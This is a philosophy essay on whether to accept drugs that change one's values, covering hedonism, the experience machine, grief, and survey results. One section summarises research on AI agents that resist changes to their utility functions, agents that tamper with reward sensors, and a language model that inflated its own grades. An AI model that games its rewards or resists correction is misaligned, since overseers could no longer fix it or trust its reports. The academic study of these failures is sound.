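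Someone might instead say that lives with such different desires can't be compared. Arneson pointed out that, if so, we should be neither glad nor sad for a friend who swallowed the pill by accident. But few people would feel neutral on learning that a friend had woken up indifferent to his wife.

### Two selves, two verdicts

A small calculation shows why asking Ruth what she thinks afterwards will not settle the matter. Score her life out of ten for projects and attachments, and again for mood. Without the pill she gets 8 for projects and 3 for mood. With it she gets 1 and 10. Ruth now gives projects a weight of 0.7 and mood a weight of 0.3, so she values her present life at

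0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5.

The pill would change her weights as well as her life, to 0.1 for projects and 0.9 for mood.

| Who is judging | Life without the pill | Life with the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth now | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| Ruth after the pill | 3.5 | 9.1 |

Ruth refuses the pill because, by her present values, her life scores 6.5 without it and only 3.7 with it. If someone slipped her the pill anyway, she would be glad, because by her new values her life would score 9.1, compared with 3.5 had she not taken it. Tomasik (2014), an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, describes the same reversal with an experience machine that would convince you that your family and the whole world were perfectly happy. You would refuse to enter because your family would still need you, but once inside you would have no complaint.

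Supporters of the pill may cite how grateful Ruth would be, but this is weak evidence because the pill produces the gratitude along with everything else. A drug that did nothing except make people grateful for having taken it would be praised just as much. Her gratitude would be better evidence if she judged the pill by standards she already had. If she still cared about bridges and found that she inspected them better when calm, the present Ruth would have to take that seriously.

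Ruth's refusal also depends on the weights and scores. With a weight of *p* on projects, she values life without the pill at 3 + 5*p* and life with it at 10 − 9*p*, so she should refuse only if *p* is more than one half. If her anxiety were severe enough to have spoiled her work and worn out her sister, her present life might score 4 for projects and 1 for mood. With the same weights as before, that life is worth 3.1 to her and life with the pill is worth 3.7, so she could accept the pill without having changed her mind about what matters.

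Value preservation differs from status quo bias, which is an unjustified preference for how things already are. A calm Ruth would refuse a pill that made her anxious, just as an anxious Ruth refuses one that would make her calm, and both refusals may look like conservatism to an observer. But someone guided by her present values will accept a change to her condition when those values support it.

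### Agents that can rewrite their goals

Computer scientists have worked out part of this argument for artificial agents, whose goals they can write down exactly. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an agent that maximises it chooses the action with the highest expected number. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification.

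Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved that whether an agent would refuse to change its utility function depends on how it judges the future. In their example, a chess program gets rewards for legal moves and for winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum, 1. If the program judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, it will make the replacement and lose any reason to win. If it judges the future by its current function and foresees that its altered self would play badly, it will leave the function alone. If it uses its current function but fails to foresee that its behaviour would change, it will be indifferent to the replacement and may ruin itself by accident.

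The first kind of program decides as Ruth would if she compared 6.5 with 9.1, and the second kind decides as she would if she compared 6.5 with 3.7. Everitt and colleagues measure success by the original utility function, so they call it "nearly tautological" that the second kind does well. The proof shows what follows from judging by one's current values, but it gives no independent reason to trust those values.

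Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, asked when an agent would deceive itself by tampering with the sensor that reports its reward. They showed that an agent gains nothing by tampering if its utility depends only on the state of the world apart from the tampering. But if its utility depends on the reported reward, it does best by jamming the sensor at its maximum. Similarly, they wrote, a reward-maximising agent would enter Nozick's experience machine, but an agent that cares about the state of the world would not. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained a small language model to summarise news articles and rewarded it with its own grades. The grades rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while the model's measured accuracy stayed near 0.05.

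A person who cares only about how she feels is in the same position as the agent that maximises reported reward. Her present values give her a reason to enter the experience machine, so the argument cannot refute hedonism. It explains why people who care about other things refuse, but it does not show whether they are right to care about those things.

### Changing in order to get what one wants

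An agent's present values sometimes give it a reason to change them. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a criminal AI system that agrees to add law-abiding goals to its own to avoid incarceration. *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (MacIntosh, 1992) discusses similar situations for people, in which others will treat you as you would like only if you are not trying to satisfy your current preferences as fully as possible. Suppose Ruth's phone calls are slowly driving her sister away. Her love for her sister would then be a reason to take a pill that made her need her sister less.

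Gandhi might also have a reason to take the pill that would make him willing to kill. An internet forum user called erratio asked what Gandhi should do if he were the only person who could kill a researcher about to complete a disastrous artificial intelligence. If his pacifism means wanting as few people as possible to die violently, he may have to take the pill, but if it means never being a killer, he will refuse, even though more people will die.

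Ruth's concern for bridges is ambiguous in the same way. She may only want them to stay up, in which case she can take the pill once she has found a competent successor. But if she wants to be someone who looks after bridges, a successor doesn't help, and value preservation gives her a much stronger reason to refuse, because the pill would destroy part of what she wants as well as her motive for pursuing it.

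### Education and recovery

One objection is that if present values always decide the matter, nobody should go to university or give up heroin, since students come to care about things that once bored them and addicts want heroin now. This is a fair objection to at least some versions of the argument. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that judges by its current utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in that function. If learning would change the function, the agent will want to make itself unable to learn.

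People are usually less rigid, because they also have views about their own values. Many addicts want heroin and also want to stop wanting it, and both desires are among their present values. Yudkowsky has written that if he learned that his ability to care about other people was neurologically damaged, he would take a pill to repair it. A student may suspect that her taste in music is poor and hope that a good teacher will improve it. She can't say in advance what she will end up liking, but she can welcome the change because she trusts how it will happen. She will hear the music and the teacher will give her reasons, whereas Arneson's pill gives him no reason to prefer sermons to Sam.

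This reply does not cover an addict who is content to remain one. If he cares about his health and his children, he has a reason to recover. If his addiction harms nothing he values, value preservation gives him no reason to recover, and anyone who thinks he should must argue that his values are mistaken. Many people would readily say that about heroin, but then they can't reject the same kind of argument without considering it when someone applies it to Ruth's devotion to worrying about bridges.

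### Values that come from the distress

Ruth's refusal to take the pill may be another symptom of her anxiety. The anxiety led her to become a bridge inspector, and so helped form the values behind her refusal.

The origin of a value does not discredit it, though. A woman who became a doctor because her brother died young may have excellent reasons to value medicine, and few people would tell her to distrust that value because it came from grief. Ruth's values after the pill would also have a cause, and the pill is not obviously a better source of values than fifty years of anxiety.

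Distress is more worrying when it leads someone to refuse because of false beliefs. If Ruth thinks that bridges would start falling down without her, or that her sister's trains arrive safely because she worries about them, her refusal rests partly on a mistake and fails by her own standards. Depression can similarly convince a patient that no treatment will help. In these cases one should correct the belief and then ask again.

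Ruth could also check whether her answer changes with her state. If she refuses as firmly on a calm day as she does at three in the morning, panic is less likely to be the reason. She has few calm days, though. A short-acting version of the drug would give her more, but she would then be relying on the opinion of someone the drug had already changed.

### Which Ruth to ask

The philosopher Krister Bykvist examined the conflict between earlier and later preferences in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006). His example is someone who will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. Unlike Ruth, who would be pleased either way, she would regret either choice. Bykvist argued that what you prudentially ought to do depends on the attitudes you would have towards a life while leading it, and not on how you would have felt about it if you had never led it.

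Bykvist's principle seems to favour the pill, because it appears to compare Ruth's score for her present life, 6.5, with calm Ruth's score for hers, 9.1. But the two Ruths use different weights, so a point on one scale may not be worth a point on the other. Ruth has also already lived for fifty years, and those years belong to both of her possible lives. If she takes the pill, her life will still include this evening, when she strongly wants not to take it, so the principle does not clearly allow her to ignore what she wants tonight.

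A separate question is how much a wish should count once the person no longer has it. Hardly anyone thinks that Ruth at fifty owes herself the pony she wanted at eight. But tonight she still wants to go on caring about her sister, which is a reason to treat that wish differently, although it too will be an old wish once she has taken the pill.

The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a different problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach you something you can't learn any other way, and also change what you care about most. She imagines that you have a chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have done it are delighted and say that you can't understand until you try. You don't know what being a vampire is like, so you can't work out how much you would value it, and your friends are judging it as vampires, with values that may have changed. Paul thinks that having a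 first child can be like this too.

After a lifetime of anxiety, Ruth may have little idea what lasting calm is like, so perhaps she should not trust the 10 for mood at all. But she may not need that figure to decide. With her present weights and a score of 1 for projects, the pill would be worth taking only if mood scored more than 19 on a ten-point scale. Gandhi likewise doesn't need to know how it feels to enjoy murder, because he knows what he would do if he enjoyed it.

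Paul's problem is more serious for milder pills. If a pill would lower the score for Ruth's projects only from 8 to 6, she should take it if her mood would rise above about 7.7, so she needs a fairly good idea of what calm is worth to her. She can get some evidence from holidays, from the relief after a false alarm, and from people like her who have become calmer. Paul would say that such evidence leaves out what it would be like for Ruth. Paul suggests that we sometimes have to decide whether we want to find out who we would become. Whether Ruth wants to find out depends on her present values, so even this way of choosing depends on them.

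### Mill's judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed a seemingly neutral test for which of two pleasures is better, which is to ask people who have experienced both and go by what all or almost all of them prefer. He thought they would rather be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that a fool who disagreed would do so because he knew only his own side of the question.

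Mill was a kind of hedonist, so his test shows that a hedonist need not tell everyone to swap a demanding life for an easy one. But it is hard to find judges for Ruth's case. Someone who has taken the pill remembers loving her work but no longer loves it, and remembering an old enthusiasm is a bit like reading about someone else's. If she stops taking the drug and her old values return, her preference may well return with them. Switching back and forth would give her a confident verdict in each state, but none from a position outside both.

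Mill partly answered this by requiring judges who could still appreciate and enjoy both kinds of pleasure. He thought that people who drift from higher pleasures to lower ones have often lost the capacity for the higher. His requirement would disqualify Ruth after the pill, since she could no longer enjoy caring about a bridge, but it might equally disqualify her beforehand if she is too anxious to enjoy an idle afternoon. The test works best for a pill that leaves a person able to value both work and calm, but such a pill threatens her present values much less.

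### A series of small pills

People can also lose their values through a series of reasonable choices. In *Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes* (2012), the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagined offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would reduce his reluctance to murder by 1 per cent. Gandhi would still be extremely peaceful, and he could save lives with the money, so he accepts. He then receives a second offer on the same terms. He is now slightly less reluctant to murder, so he has slightly less reason to refuse. As the offers continue, he becomes very rich and eventually becomes a murderer.

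(A reader posting as scmbradley pointed out that the pill must remove one percentage point each time. A hundred such pills would leave no reluctance at all. If each pill removed 1 per cent of whatever reluctance remained, Gandhi would still have about 37 per cent of it after a hundred.)

The same route could lead Ruth to the life she refused. Suppose a doctor divides her pill into six smaller ones. Each lowers the weight she gives to projects by 0.1, and she loses some of her projects but gains a better mood.

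| Pill | Projects and mood afterwards | Weight on projects when she takes it | Her score before and after, by that weight | Score afterwards by Ruth's original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.5 and 4.5 | 0.7 | 6.5, then 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Second | 7 and 5.5 | 0.6 | 6.3, then 6.4 | 6.55 |
| Third | 6 and 7 | 0.5 | 6.25, then 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Fourth | 5 and 8 | 0.4 | 6.6, then 6.8 | 5.9 |
| Fifth | 3.5 and 9 | 0.3 | 7.1, then 7.35 | 5.15 |
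| Sixth | 1 and 10 | 0.2 | 7.9, then 8.2 | 3.7 |

Each pill is an improvement by the values Ruth holds when she takes it. But by the values she started with, the first pill makes her life slightly better, the second undoes some of that gain, and from the third onwards she is worse off than if she had taken none. She ends up with exactly the life she rejected when the doctor offered it all at once.

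Ruth makes this mistake only if she considers each pill by itself. Like the chess program that doesn't predict its own changed behaviour, she judges the next pill by her current values but forgets that someone with different values will decide about the one after it. If she foresees all six, she should compare her present 6.5 with the final 3.7 and refuse the first pill, even though stopping after one would have suited her best.

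Alexander's solution is to choose a stopping point in advance and make a credible commitment to it. He calls this a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on the same option because it stands out. An arbitrary limit is hard to defend, since a Gandhi who has stopped at 95 per cent of his old reluctance can always argue that 94 is little worse. A limit works better if the later self can still see the reason for it. For Ruth, either "one pill" or "nothing that makes me care less about my sister" might work.

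The fence still puts the earlier Ruth in charge of the later one. After the first pill, she will think the second is a good idea, and she will be right by the values she has then. If she had put up a fence at sixteen, she might never have come to care about bridges. Anyone who defends the fence has to explain why tonight's Ruth should have more authority than next month's, and the fact that she comes first is a weak reason. The fence is easier to defend if the later changes would come from the drug alone, with no new reasons or experience behind them.

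After the first pill, Ruth would no longer fully agree with her limit, so she would also need help keeping to it. She could ask her sister to lock the other five pills away, but her sister has wanted fewer phone calls from her for about thirty years and so may want her to take more.

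## The case for accepting, and the dispute over whether distress is worth keeping

Ruth's sister supports the pill because she wants fewer phone calls, but she could make a better case for it. A hedonist about well-being would say that Ruth's sleepless nights were simply bad for her, and that her attachment to bridges, or to being the person she is, affects her well-being only through how it makes her feel. On this view, Ruth should take the pill for her own sake if she would survive it and the calm would last.

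Almost everyone agrees that pleasure is good for the person who feels it and that pain is bad, but people disagree about whether anything else is good or bad in this way. Bramble explains the appeal of hedonism by saying that something with no effect on a person's experiences does not seem to "touch" her enough to help or harm her. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, repeats D. W. Haslett's challenge to explain why something that could make no difference to our experiences would still leave us worse off. The natural answer is to give an example, such as a woman named Ruth whose sister has despised her for thirty years and will never let it show. Many people would think that Ruth's life had gone worse than she supposed, and a hedonist has to deny it.

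The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette makes a more ambitious argument in the 80,000 Hours interview *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things that intrinsically matter*. She thinks that intrinsic goodness is a quality of conscious experience, which we feel whenever we feel pleasure. On her view, Ruth would feel the goodness of calm and would not have to infer it. But this could show at most that calm is good, not that only feelings are good. If some goods are not feelings, we would not find them by examining our feelings, so failing to find them there is no evidence against them.

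Someone can also think that only experiences make a life go well without being a hedonist. Kraut (2024) thinks virtue has no value if it involves no conscious thoughts, feelings or desires. But the experiences he values include intellectual exploration, feelings of loving and being loved, and a sense of accomplishment, so a good inner life is more than a pleasant one. On this view, Ruth would have to ask what she would feel besides calm. If she no longer felt much for her sister, the pill could be bad for her even though it made her happier.

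Few philosophers are hedonists. In a separate defence of the view, Bramble (2016) names four notable recent exceptions, including Ben Bradley, who later wrote the chapter on hedonism in *The Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics* (2026). A conference paper by Moore (2026) discusses a dispute about what pleasure is. A hot bath and a finished proof feel so different that there may be no single feeling for hedonists to count. Some hedonists answer that pleasures have only an attitude in common, such as liking. If they are right, a pill could make Ruth's evenings pleasant just by changing what she likes.

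### From refusing to being better off

Most philosophers reject hedonism because of the experience machine. Spelled out in steps, their inference is roughly this:

1. Most people would refuse to plug in.
2. The best explanation is that something besides their experience matters to them.
3. What nearly everyone wants for its own sake is probably good for them.
4. So something besides experience is probably good for them.

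Silverstein accepts that people want more than pleasant experiences but denies that this shows what is good for them. He thinks the word "matters" obscures the difference between what people want and what is good for them. Whether it rains today may matter to Ruth because she hopes it won't, but that doesn't make dry weather part of her well-being.

He then imagines that tobacco companies have added a chemical to cigarettes that makes almost everyone crave smoking for its own sake. The smokers get no pleasure from it and neglect everything else. They refuse a proven cure because all they want is another cigarette. Smoking does them no good, even though almost everyone wants it for its own sake.

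The example shows that such desires can mislead, but the inference is only probabilistic. Non-hedonists can also explain what has gone wrong for the smokers, who have lost their friends and work as well as their pleasure. And the wish to avoid the machine doesn't look much like a chemical craving, since people can give reasons for it and usually still have it after thinking it over.

Bramble doubts that Nozick meant to argue from desire to value. Nozick wrote in 1989 that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that its importance is why we desire it. On Bramble's reading, Nozick's only purpose in asking whether you would plug in is to get you to see that life in the tank would not be best for someone. If so, Silverstein has to show that this judgement is unreliable too.

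### Where the wish for reality comes from

Silverstein tries to do this by explaining how people come to want contact with reality. He borrows a theory from the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton that people learn to want whatever has made them happy. Someone takes up philosophy because she enjoys it, and eventually she wants to do it for its own sake, even when it is no fun. Silverstein adds Henry Sidgwick's "paradox of hedonism", that people who aim only at pleasure get less of it than people absorbed in something else. Experience therefore weakens the wish for pleasure alone and strengthens the wish for friendship or knowledge.

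People also repeatedly find that deception leads to suffering, so they come to want the truth for its own sake. Silverstein thinks this desire is a poor guide to whether to enter the machine, because people developed it in a world where it helped them, and deception in the machine never leads to suffering.

He then claims that if all our desires grow out of happiness, the best explanation is that happiness is the only thing good for us. This claim is much weaker, because pleasure might be how people find out what is good for them without being the only good, just as a taste for sweetness led our ancestors to fruit that also fed them.

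Bramble makes three objections to the more modest claim. Silverstein doesn't explain how a person's desire for reality would lead them to judge that reality is good for people in general. He also needs to say which judgements about well-being are sound, because an explanation that discredits all of them would also discredit the judgement that pleasure is good. Finally, Bramble finds it obvious that plugging in would not be best, even though he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake.

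The philosopher Roger Crisp gives an evolutionary version of the explanation, in which early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive and those who valued real achievement became better hunters. This version has a similar problem, since natural selection presumably also explains why we care so much about pleasure and pain.

Silverstein's theory does fit part of Ruth's life. Each time a late train arrives safely, she feels relief, which rewards her for worrying and calling. Over the years, this could persuade her that calling is just what a loving sister does. She would then have good reason to doubt that the calls matter in themselves, but no reason to doubt that her sister matters.

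### What people picture when they picture the machine

Rawlette, then publishing as Sharon Hewitt, had argued in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us about hedonism?* (Hewitt 2010) that intuitions do not always respond to stipulations. Nozick can stipulate that the machine never fails, but a reader may still be afraid of it. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. Hewitt recommended describing in concrete detail what would make failure impossible, and thought that the machine might then seem less bad.

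Silverstein is on her side, but this doesn't worry him. He thinks readers can imagine a reliable machine if they try, perhaps by supposing they get a trial run, and that most would still refuse. Bramble suggests asking whether plugging in was best for someone whose machine worked, rather than whether readers would choose it. Suppose a stranger plugged in forty years ago and died happy last week. Nothing can go wrong for him now, so if his life still seems to have gone less well than he believed, fear of a breakdown is unlikely to be the reason.

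Hewitt also argued that hedonists should expect people to have anti-hedonist feelings. If people are happier when they treat friendship and knowledge as ends in themselves, hedonism gives them a reason to do so. But someone who thinks friendship and knowledge are good in themselves would expect the same feelings. The feelings then wouldn't be evidence for either view. That helps hedonists, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to plug in.

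Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended hedonism in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) groups them with several philosophers who think irrelevant factors distort people's reactions. One such factor is the difficulty of giving up responsibility for loved ones, since moral feelings can easily influence a judgement about one's own good. Nozick tried to prevent this by giving everyone a machine, but a woman who has spent her life worrying about her sister may still feel needed. Silverstein adds that life in the tank may seem ugly or unworthy of a human being, and that no stipulation can remove those reactions. A life that looks unattractive might still go very well for the person living it.

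The philosopher Kieran Setiya replies that you would not wish the tank on someone you love. People who love someone want what is good for her, so their horror at the tank seems to be about her well-being and not her duties. The reply is good but not conclusive, because parents also want their children to be admirable, and someone who plugs in is lost to everyone who loves her.

Refusing the experience machine may also be poor evidence that people value reality over happiness. *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Well-Being* describes an offer of an extremely happy and productive life that would make other people happier too, on condition that you leave your home, family and friends and never see them again. Most people would refuse this as well, although nothing in it is fake. Their attachment to the lives they have may also explain why they refuse the machine.

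Lin (2016), in *How To Use the Experience Machine*, avoids the problem by comparing two lives that feel the same from the inside and asking how good each is for the person living it. This comparison doesn't require anyone to leave anything behind. Lin concludes that the thought experiment gives us some reason to reject hedonism, though not a decisive one.

His question has to be about how good the lives are, because a choice between them would show less about whether people accept hedonism. Suppose a woman is 99 per cent sure that hedonism is true, but thinks that if it is false, contact with reality is worth 10 points to her. Choosing the real life has an expected benefit of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 points, and she gives up no pleasure, so she would choose it despite being almost certain of hedonism. So when people pick reality over an equally pleasant machine, as most did in Rowland's survey, the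 choice alone doesn't show that they think hedonism is false.

### Caring about the real world anyway

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks people can refuse the machine without first deciding what well-being is. Suppose someone offers you a false but more entertaining history of Rome, with a button that will make you believe it. You can decline because you want to know what happened in Rome, without claiming that the truth would be better for you. Carlsmith thinks caring about reality in this way is legitimate but not compulsory. He has a friend who would like to plug in once the world's problems were solved, and he would be glad for that friend to have the chance.

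Carlsmith also thinks that discussions of the machine leave too much unsaid. A simulated world with other conscious people in it, whose users knew where they were, would preserve much of what people want from life. In his own, bleaker version, your friends are crude puppets and the machine corrupts your reasoning as well as your senses. A physicist inside it works with delight on a grand theory, but her data are false even by the standards of the simulation and her arguments are full of elementary mistakes. Carlsmith imagines that she would want to leave if she found out, because she had been trying to understand physics and not just to enjoy herself. He himself would hesitate to leave if life outside felt drab and exhausted, because what he most wants from experience is to be awake and absorbed.

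This is a persuasive defence of being allowed to refuse, though a hedonist can give the same reply she would give Yudkowsky, that the physicist has chosen a life that is worse for her. Ruth would stay in the real world, so the argument helps her only if some of her distress is itself a way of being in touch with reality, as fear may be for an inspector looking at a crack.

### The grief pill

In 2010 the American writer Louis Menand asked readers of *The New Yorker* to imagine a pill for bereavement. It would remove the sleeplessness, the weeping and the loss of appetite without weakening your love for the dead person or your memory of them. If grief naturally eases after six months, the pill would let you feel today as you will feel then.

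In a reply on the website AskPhilosophers, Greenberg (2010) said he would take the pill without hesitation, though most people he had asked would not. He compared it to taking aspirin for a headache. He thinks we value the thought in an emotion, not the feeling that comes with it. When you tell a friend about an injustice, you want her to see that it was unjust, and it would not be enough for her merely to feel angry. On this view, the pill would remove only unnecessary pain, because it would leave the thought of a loss intact.

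The example of the friend shows that a feeling is not enough without the thought, but it doesn't show that the thought is enough on its own. If a friend calmly agreed that you had been wronged and then went back to her lunch, you would be disappointed. The aspirin comparison has a similar weakness, because a headache isn't about anything, whereas grief is about the person who died.

Jennifer Church, replying to Greenberg, suggested that the pain may be valuable because it makes people spend time with important thoughts, or prepares them for other kinds of pain. She also has a different theory of emotion, in which emotions are internalised actions that let us hold on to impulses we can't act on at once and work through them. Grief keeps a mourner longing for his wife as well as thinking fondly of her. Church thinks that without the feeling he would lose a crucial bond between his thoughts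 and actions.

A stronger view is that the pain is part of loving. Loving someone partly means being liable to suffer if she dies, and people would wonder whether a widower who felt nothing had loved his wife. But Menand's pill is taken after the death, when the mourner has already shown that he was liable to suffer. A pill taken in advance is more troubling, because if Ruth made herself immune to grief while her sister was alive, that might change how she loved her.

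Anyone who thinks a widower owes his dead wife the pain itself has to explain why he stops owing it after six months. If she dies in September, few people will think he betrays her by sleeping well in March, although she is still dead. Church could answer that six months of grieving have changed him in a way the pill would not. But then the pain is valuable for what it accomplishes, and we should have no objection to a pill that accomplished the same thing painlessly.

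A hedonist can agree that grief is fitting and still recommend the pill, because a feeling can fit its object without being good for the person who has it. If someone whispers a very funny joke at a funeral, amusement fits the joke, but the mourners would still do better not to laugh. To justify keeping the pain for the mourner's own sake, one has to add that it is good for people to feel what fits, and hedonists reject that kind of claim.

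### Distress about nothing

Even if fitting distress is worth keeping, much of Ruth's distress, such as her fear about late trains, is not fitting. A panic attack in a supermarket may not be about anything, and depression can begin without any loss, or outlast a loss by many years. Nobody shows love for the dead, or sees the world more accurately, by suffering in these ways. Someone might still want to keep such distress because it is familiar, or because it belongs to the story she tells about herself, but these reasons repeat the arguments from identity and loyalty.

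Many cases are mixed. Trains do occasionally crash, so a moment's unease about her sister might be reasonable, but a sleepless night is far out of proportion to the risk.

Suppose Ruth has 300 anxious nights a year, and on six of them she is worrying about a real danger. A pill that stopped all her anxiety would spare her 294 nights of pointless worry, but on one of the other six she might have realised that she had approved a bridge too quickly. She ought to prefer a pill that stopped only the pointless worry. But she can't tell which nights are which while she is lying awake, and a drug may not be able to target only the pointless ones either.

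### The Brahmin and his neighbour

In Voltaire's short tale *Story of a Good Brahmin* (1761), the distress is about something real. A rich and learned old Brahmin says he wishes he had never been born. After forty years of study he still doesn't know what time is, how he thinks, or why there is evil, and people keep asking him. Nearby lives a poor, devout old woman who has never wondered about any of this, and who thinks herself the happiest of women as long as she can sometimes get water from the Ganges to wash in. The Brahmin admits that he would be happy if he were as stupid as his neighbour, but says he would not want such happiness.

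The narrator finds that he agrees, and so does everyone he asks, but he can't make sense of this preference. If the point of life is to be happy, it hardly matters whether one is clever, and contented people know that they are contented, while clever people can't be sure that they reason well. He decides that preferring reason to happiness must be madness, though everyone seems to have the same preference, and he leaves the contradiction unexplained.

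The contradiction disappears if understanding is good for the Brahmin in itself, because he can then give up some happiness to keep it. A hedonist has to say that the Brahmin and everyone the narrator asked are mistaken about what is good for them. She could blame the mistake on pride, or point out that the Brahmin has never experienced his neighbour's life.

If pleasures simply add up, that answer also commits her to preferring a long enough life of mild pleasure to a shorter life of great pleasure. De Lazari-Radek, in *O dwóch zarzutach przeciwko hedonizmowi* ("On two objections to hedonism"), discusses a story of Crisp's in which an angel offers a soul either the life of the composer Haydn, who died at 77, or the life of an oyster. The oyster has only mild pleasures, like those of a drunk person floating in a warm bath, but it can live as long as the soul likes. If Haydn enjoys 100 units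 of pleasure a year and the oyster 1, the oyster overtakes him after 7,700 years. A hedonist who would turn the Brahmin into his neighbour should then also turn Haydn into a sufficiently long-lived oyster, unless she denies that pleasures add up so simply, as Mill did when he ranked some above others.

Voltaire, however, offers the Brahmin only two lives, one learned and miserable, the other stupid and content. The Brahmin is tormented because he cares about questions he can't answer, but plenty of philosophers have stayed cheerful without answering them. He would have much less reason to refuse a pill that took away the torment but left him his learning and curiosity.

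### Raising the whole range of mood

The British philosopher David Pearce, author of *The Hedonistic Imperative*, proposes something like this for everyone. According to Power's *The End of Suffering* (2006), Pearce wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life and replace pain with a "motivational system based on gradients of well-being". People would still have better and worse days, but even the worse ones would feel good. Pearce has also argued that raising someone's usual mood need not change what she prefers, so a woman who loves bridges and dislikes opera could keep both preferences.

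Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Ruth's mood runs from −10 to 10. A pill that simply removes distress would turn every negative mood into 0. Pearce's version would instead change each mood *m* to 6 + 0.4*m*, so her moods would range from 2 to 10.

| Event | Ruth's mood now | With distress cut off at 0 | With the whole range raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her sister dies | −9 | 0 | 2.4 |
| She finds a crack in a bridge | −6 | 0 | 3.6 |
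| Her sister's train is late | −4 | 0 | 4.4 |
| An ordinary Tuesday | 1 | 1 | 6.4 |
| Her sister gets married | 8 | 8 | 9.2 |

If distress is cut off at 0, Ruth feels the same about a death, a crack and a late train. Raising the whole range instead keeps the events in the same order, so she still feels that the crack is worse than the train. Raising the range is also better by her present values. If her projects and her weights stayed the same and her mood score rose from 3 to 9, the value she puts on her life would rise from 6.5 to 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 9 = 8.3, so she should accept.

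Pearce avoids several familiar objections. He rejects the comparison with Olds's rats because he thinks euphoria can make people more active and curious. He agrees that soma makes life flat in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, but blames that particular drug. Others object that we need the bad to appreciate the good. He replies that some people are depressed all their lives, so a person can evidently be unhappy without happiness for contrast, and he would say the same about being happy.

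Pearce compares his critics to the opponents of anaesthesia. Zurich's city fathers outlawed it in the nineteenth century because they thought pain was God's punishment for sin, and a prominent American obstetrician called labour pains "most desirable". The comparison is a fair warning that people quickly find a purpose for suffering they can't avoid. But a patient gains nothing from pain during surgery, since the surgeon already knows where the cut is, so the comparison fits Ruth's worries about trains well but her fear of cracks less so.

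The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is sympathetic to Pearce, gives the example of a hand on a hot stove. If the burn no longer hurt, something else would have to make us pull the hand away quickly. In the table, finding a crack used to lower Ruth's mood by 7 points compared with an ordinary Tuesday, and now it lowers it by 2.8. That may or may not be enough to get her out of bed to check. The gaps could stay the same size only if her best moods rose far above anything she has felt. A few people are born with little pain or anxiety, and their lives give some idea of what can go wrong.

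Keeping Ruth's preferences intact may be difficult too. *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay that defends the general idea, warns that stimulants strengthen the user's interest in whatever she is doing, so that a few activities crowd out the rest. A treatment that raised Ruth's mood in a similar way could lead her to spend her time on crosswords and neglect her other interests.

Bruce Charlton, a psychiatrist whom Power interviewed, expects that societies of perfectly happy people would lose out in competition with societies of driven ones. Pearce answers that very happy people are hard to dominate. Even if Charlton is right, his objection gives Ruth no reason to refuse for her own sake.

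Raising Ruth's mood would not make her feelings fit the world any better, either. A late train would still lower her mood by 2 points from an ordinary Tuesday, which would still be a mistake, though it would no longer hurt. When her sister died, Ruth would feel worse than on any other day in the table but, at 2.4, better than she now feels on an ordinary Tuesday. People who think grief only has to register the death as the worst thing that has happened could accept this, while those who think grief has to hurt could not, though they might accept a smaller rise. If the treatment added 4 points to every mood, late trains would no longer distress Ruth, a crack would still bother her a little, and her sister's death would still be terrible.

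## Experiments on the experience machine and the experience pill

Nozick assumed that nearly everyone would refuse the experience machine, and for more than thirty years most philosophers took this for granted. Since 2010, a few have tested it with questionnaires. Most people do refuse Nozick's original offer, but fairly small changes to the story can reduce refusals to half or less. Researchers disagree about why, particularly about how much of the refusal comes from status quo bias.

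### Waking up in the machine

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy at the University of North Carolina, asked undergraduates to imagine that they were already in the machine. In the scenario, a stranger comes to the door one Saturday morning and says that the student's whole life has been a computer program. McConnell Center's *a response to experience machine* (2022), a student essay, quotes much of what he says next. He explains that even the unpleasant parts had a purpose, such as a long queue for concert tickets that led up to the greater pleasure of the concert. He then says that the operators connected the wrong person, and that the student can either stay in the machine and forget this conversation or return to real life.

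According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, De Brigard used students who had never studied philosophy. He told some nothing about their real lives, some that they were really in a maximum-security prison in West Virginia, and some that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports that each version went to 24 students.

| What the students heard about real life | Chose reality | 95 per cent interval |
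|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 of 24 (54%) | 35% to 72% |
| They are in prison | 3 of 24 (13%) | 4% to 31% |
| They are rich artists in Monaco | 12 of 24 (50%) | 31% to 69% |

The last column gives the range within which the true share among similar students plausibly lies. For the prison version, *p* is 3/24, or 0.125, *n* is 24, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95 per cent. A standard formula, Wilson's, then gives

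(*p* + 1.96²/2*n* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + 1.96²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + 1.96²/*n*) = (0.205 ± 0.155) ÷ 1.16,

which is about 4 to 31 per cent. So most students like these would probably stay in the machine to avoid prison, but as many as three in ten might leave it.

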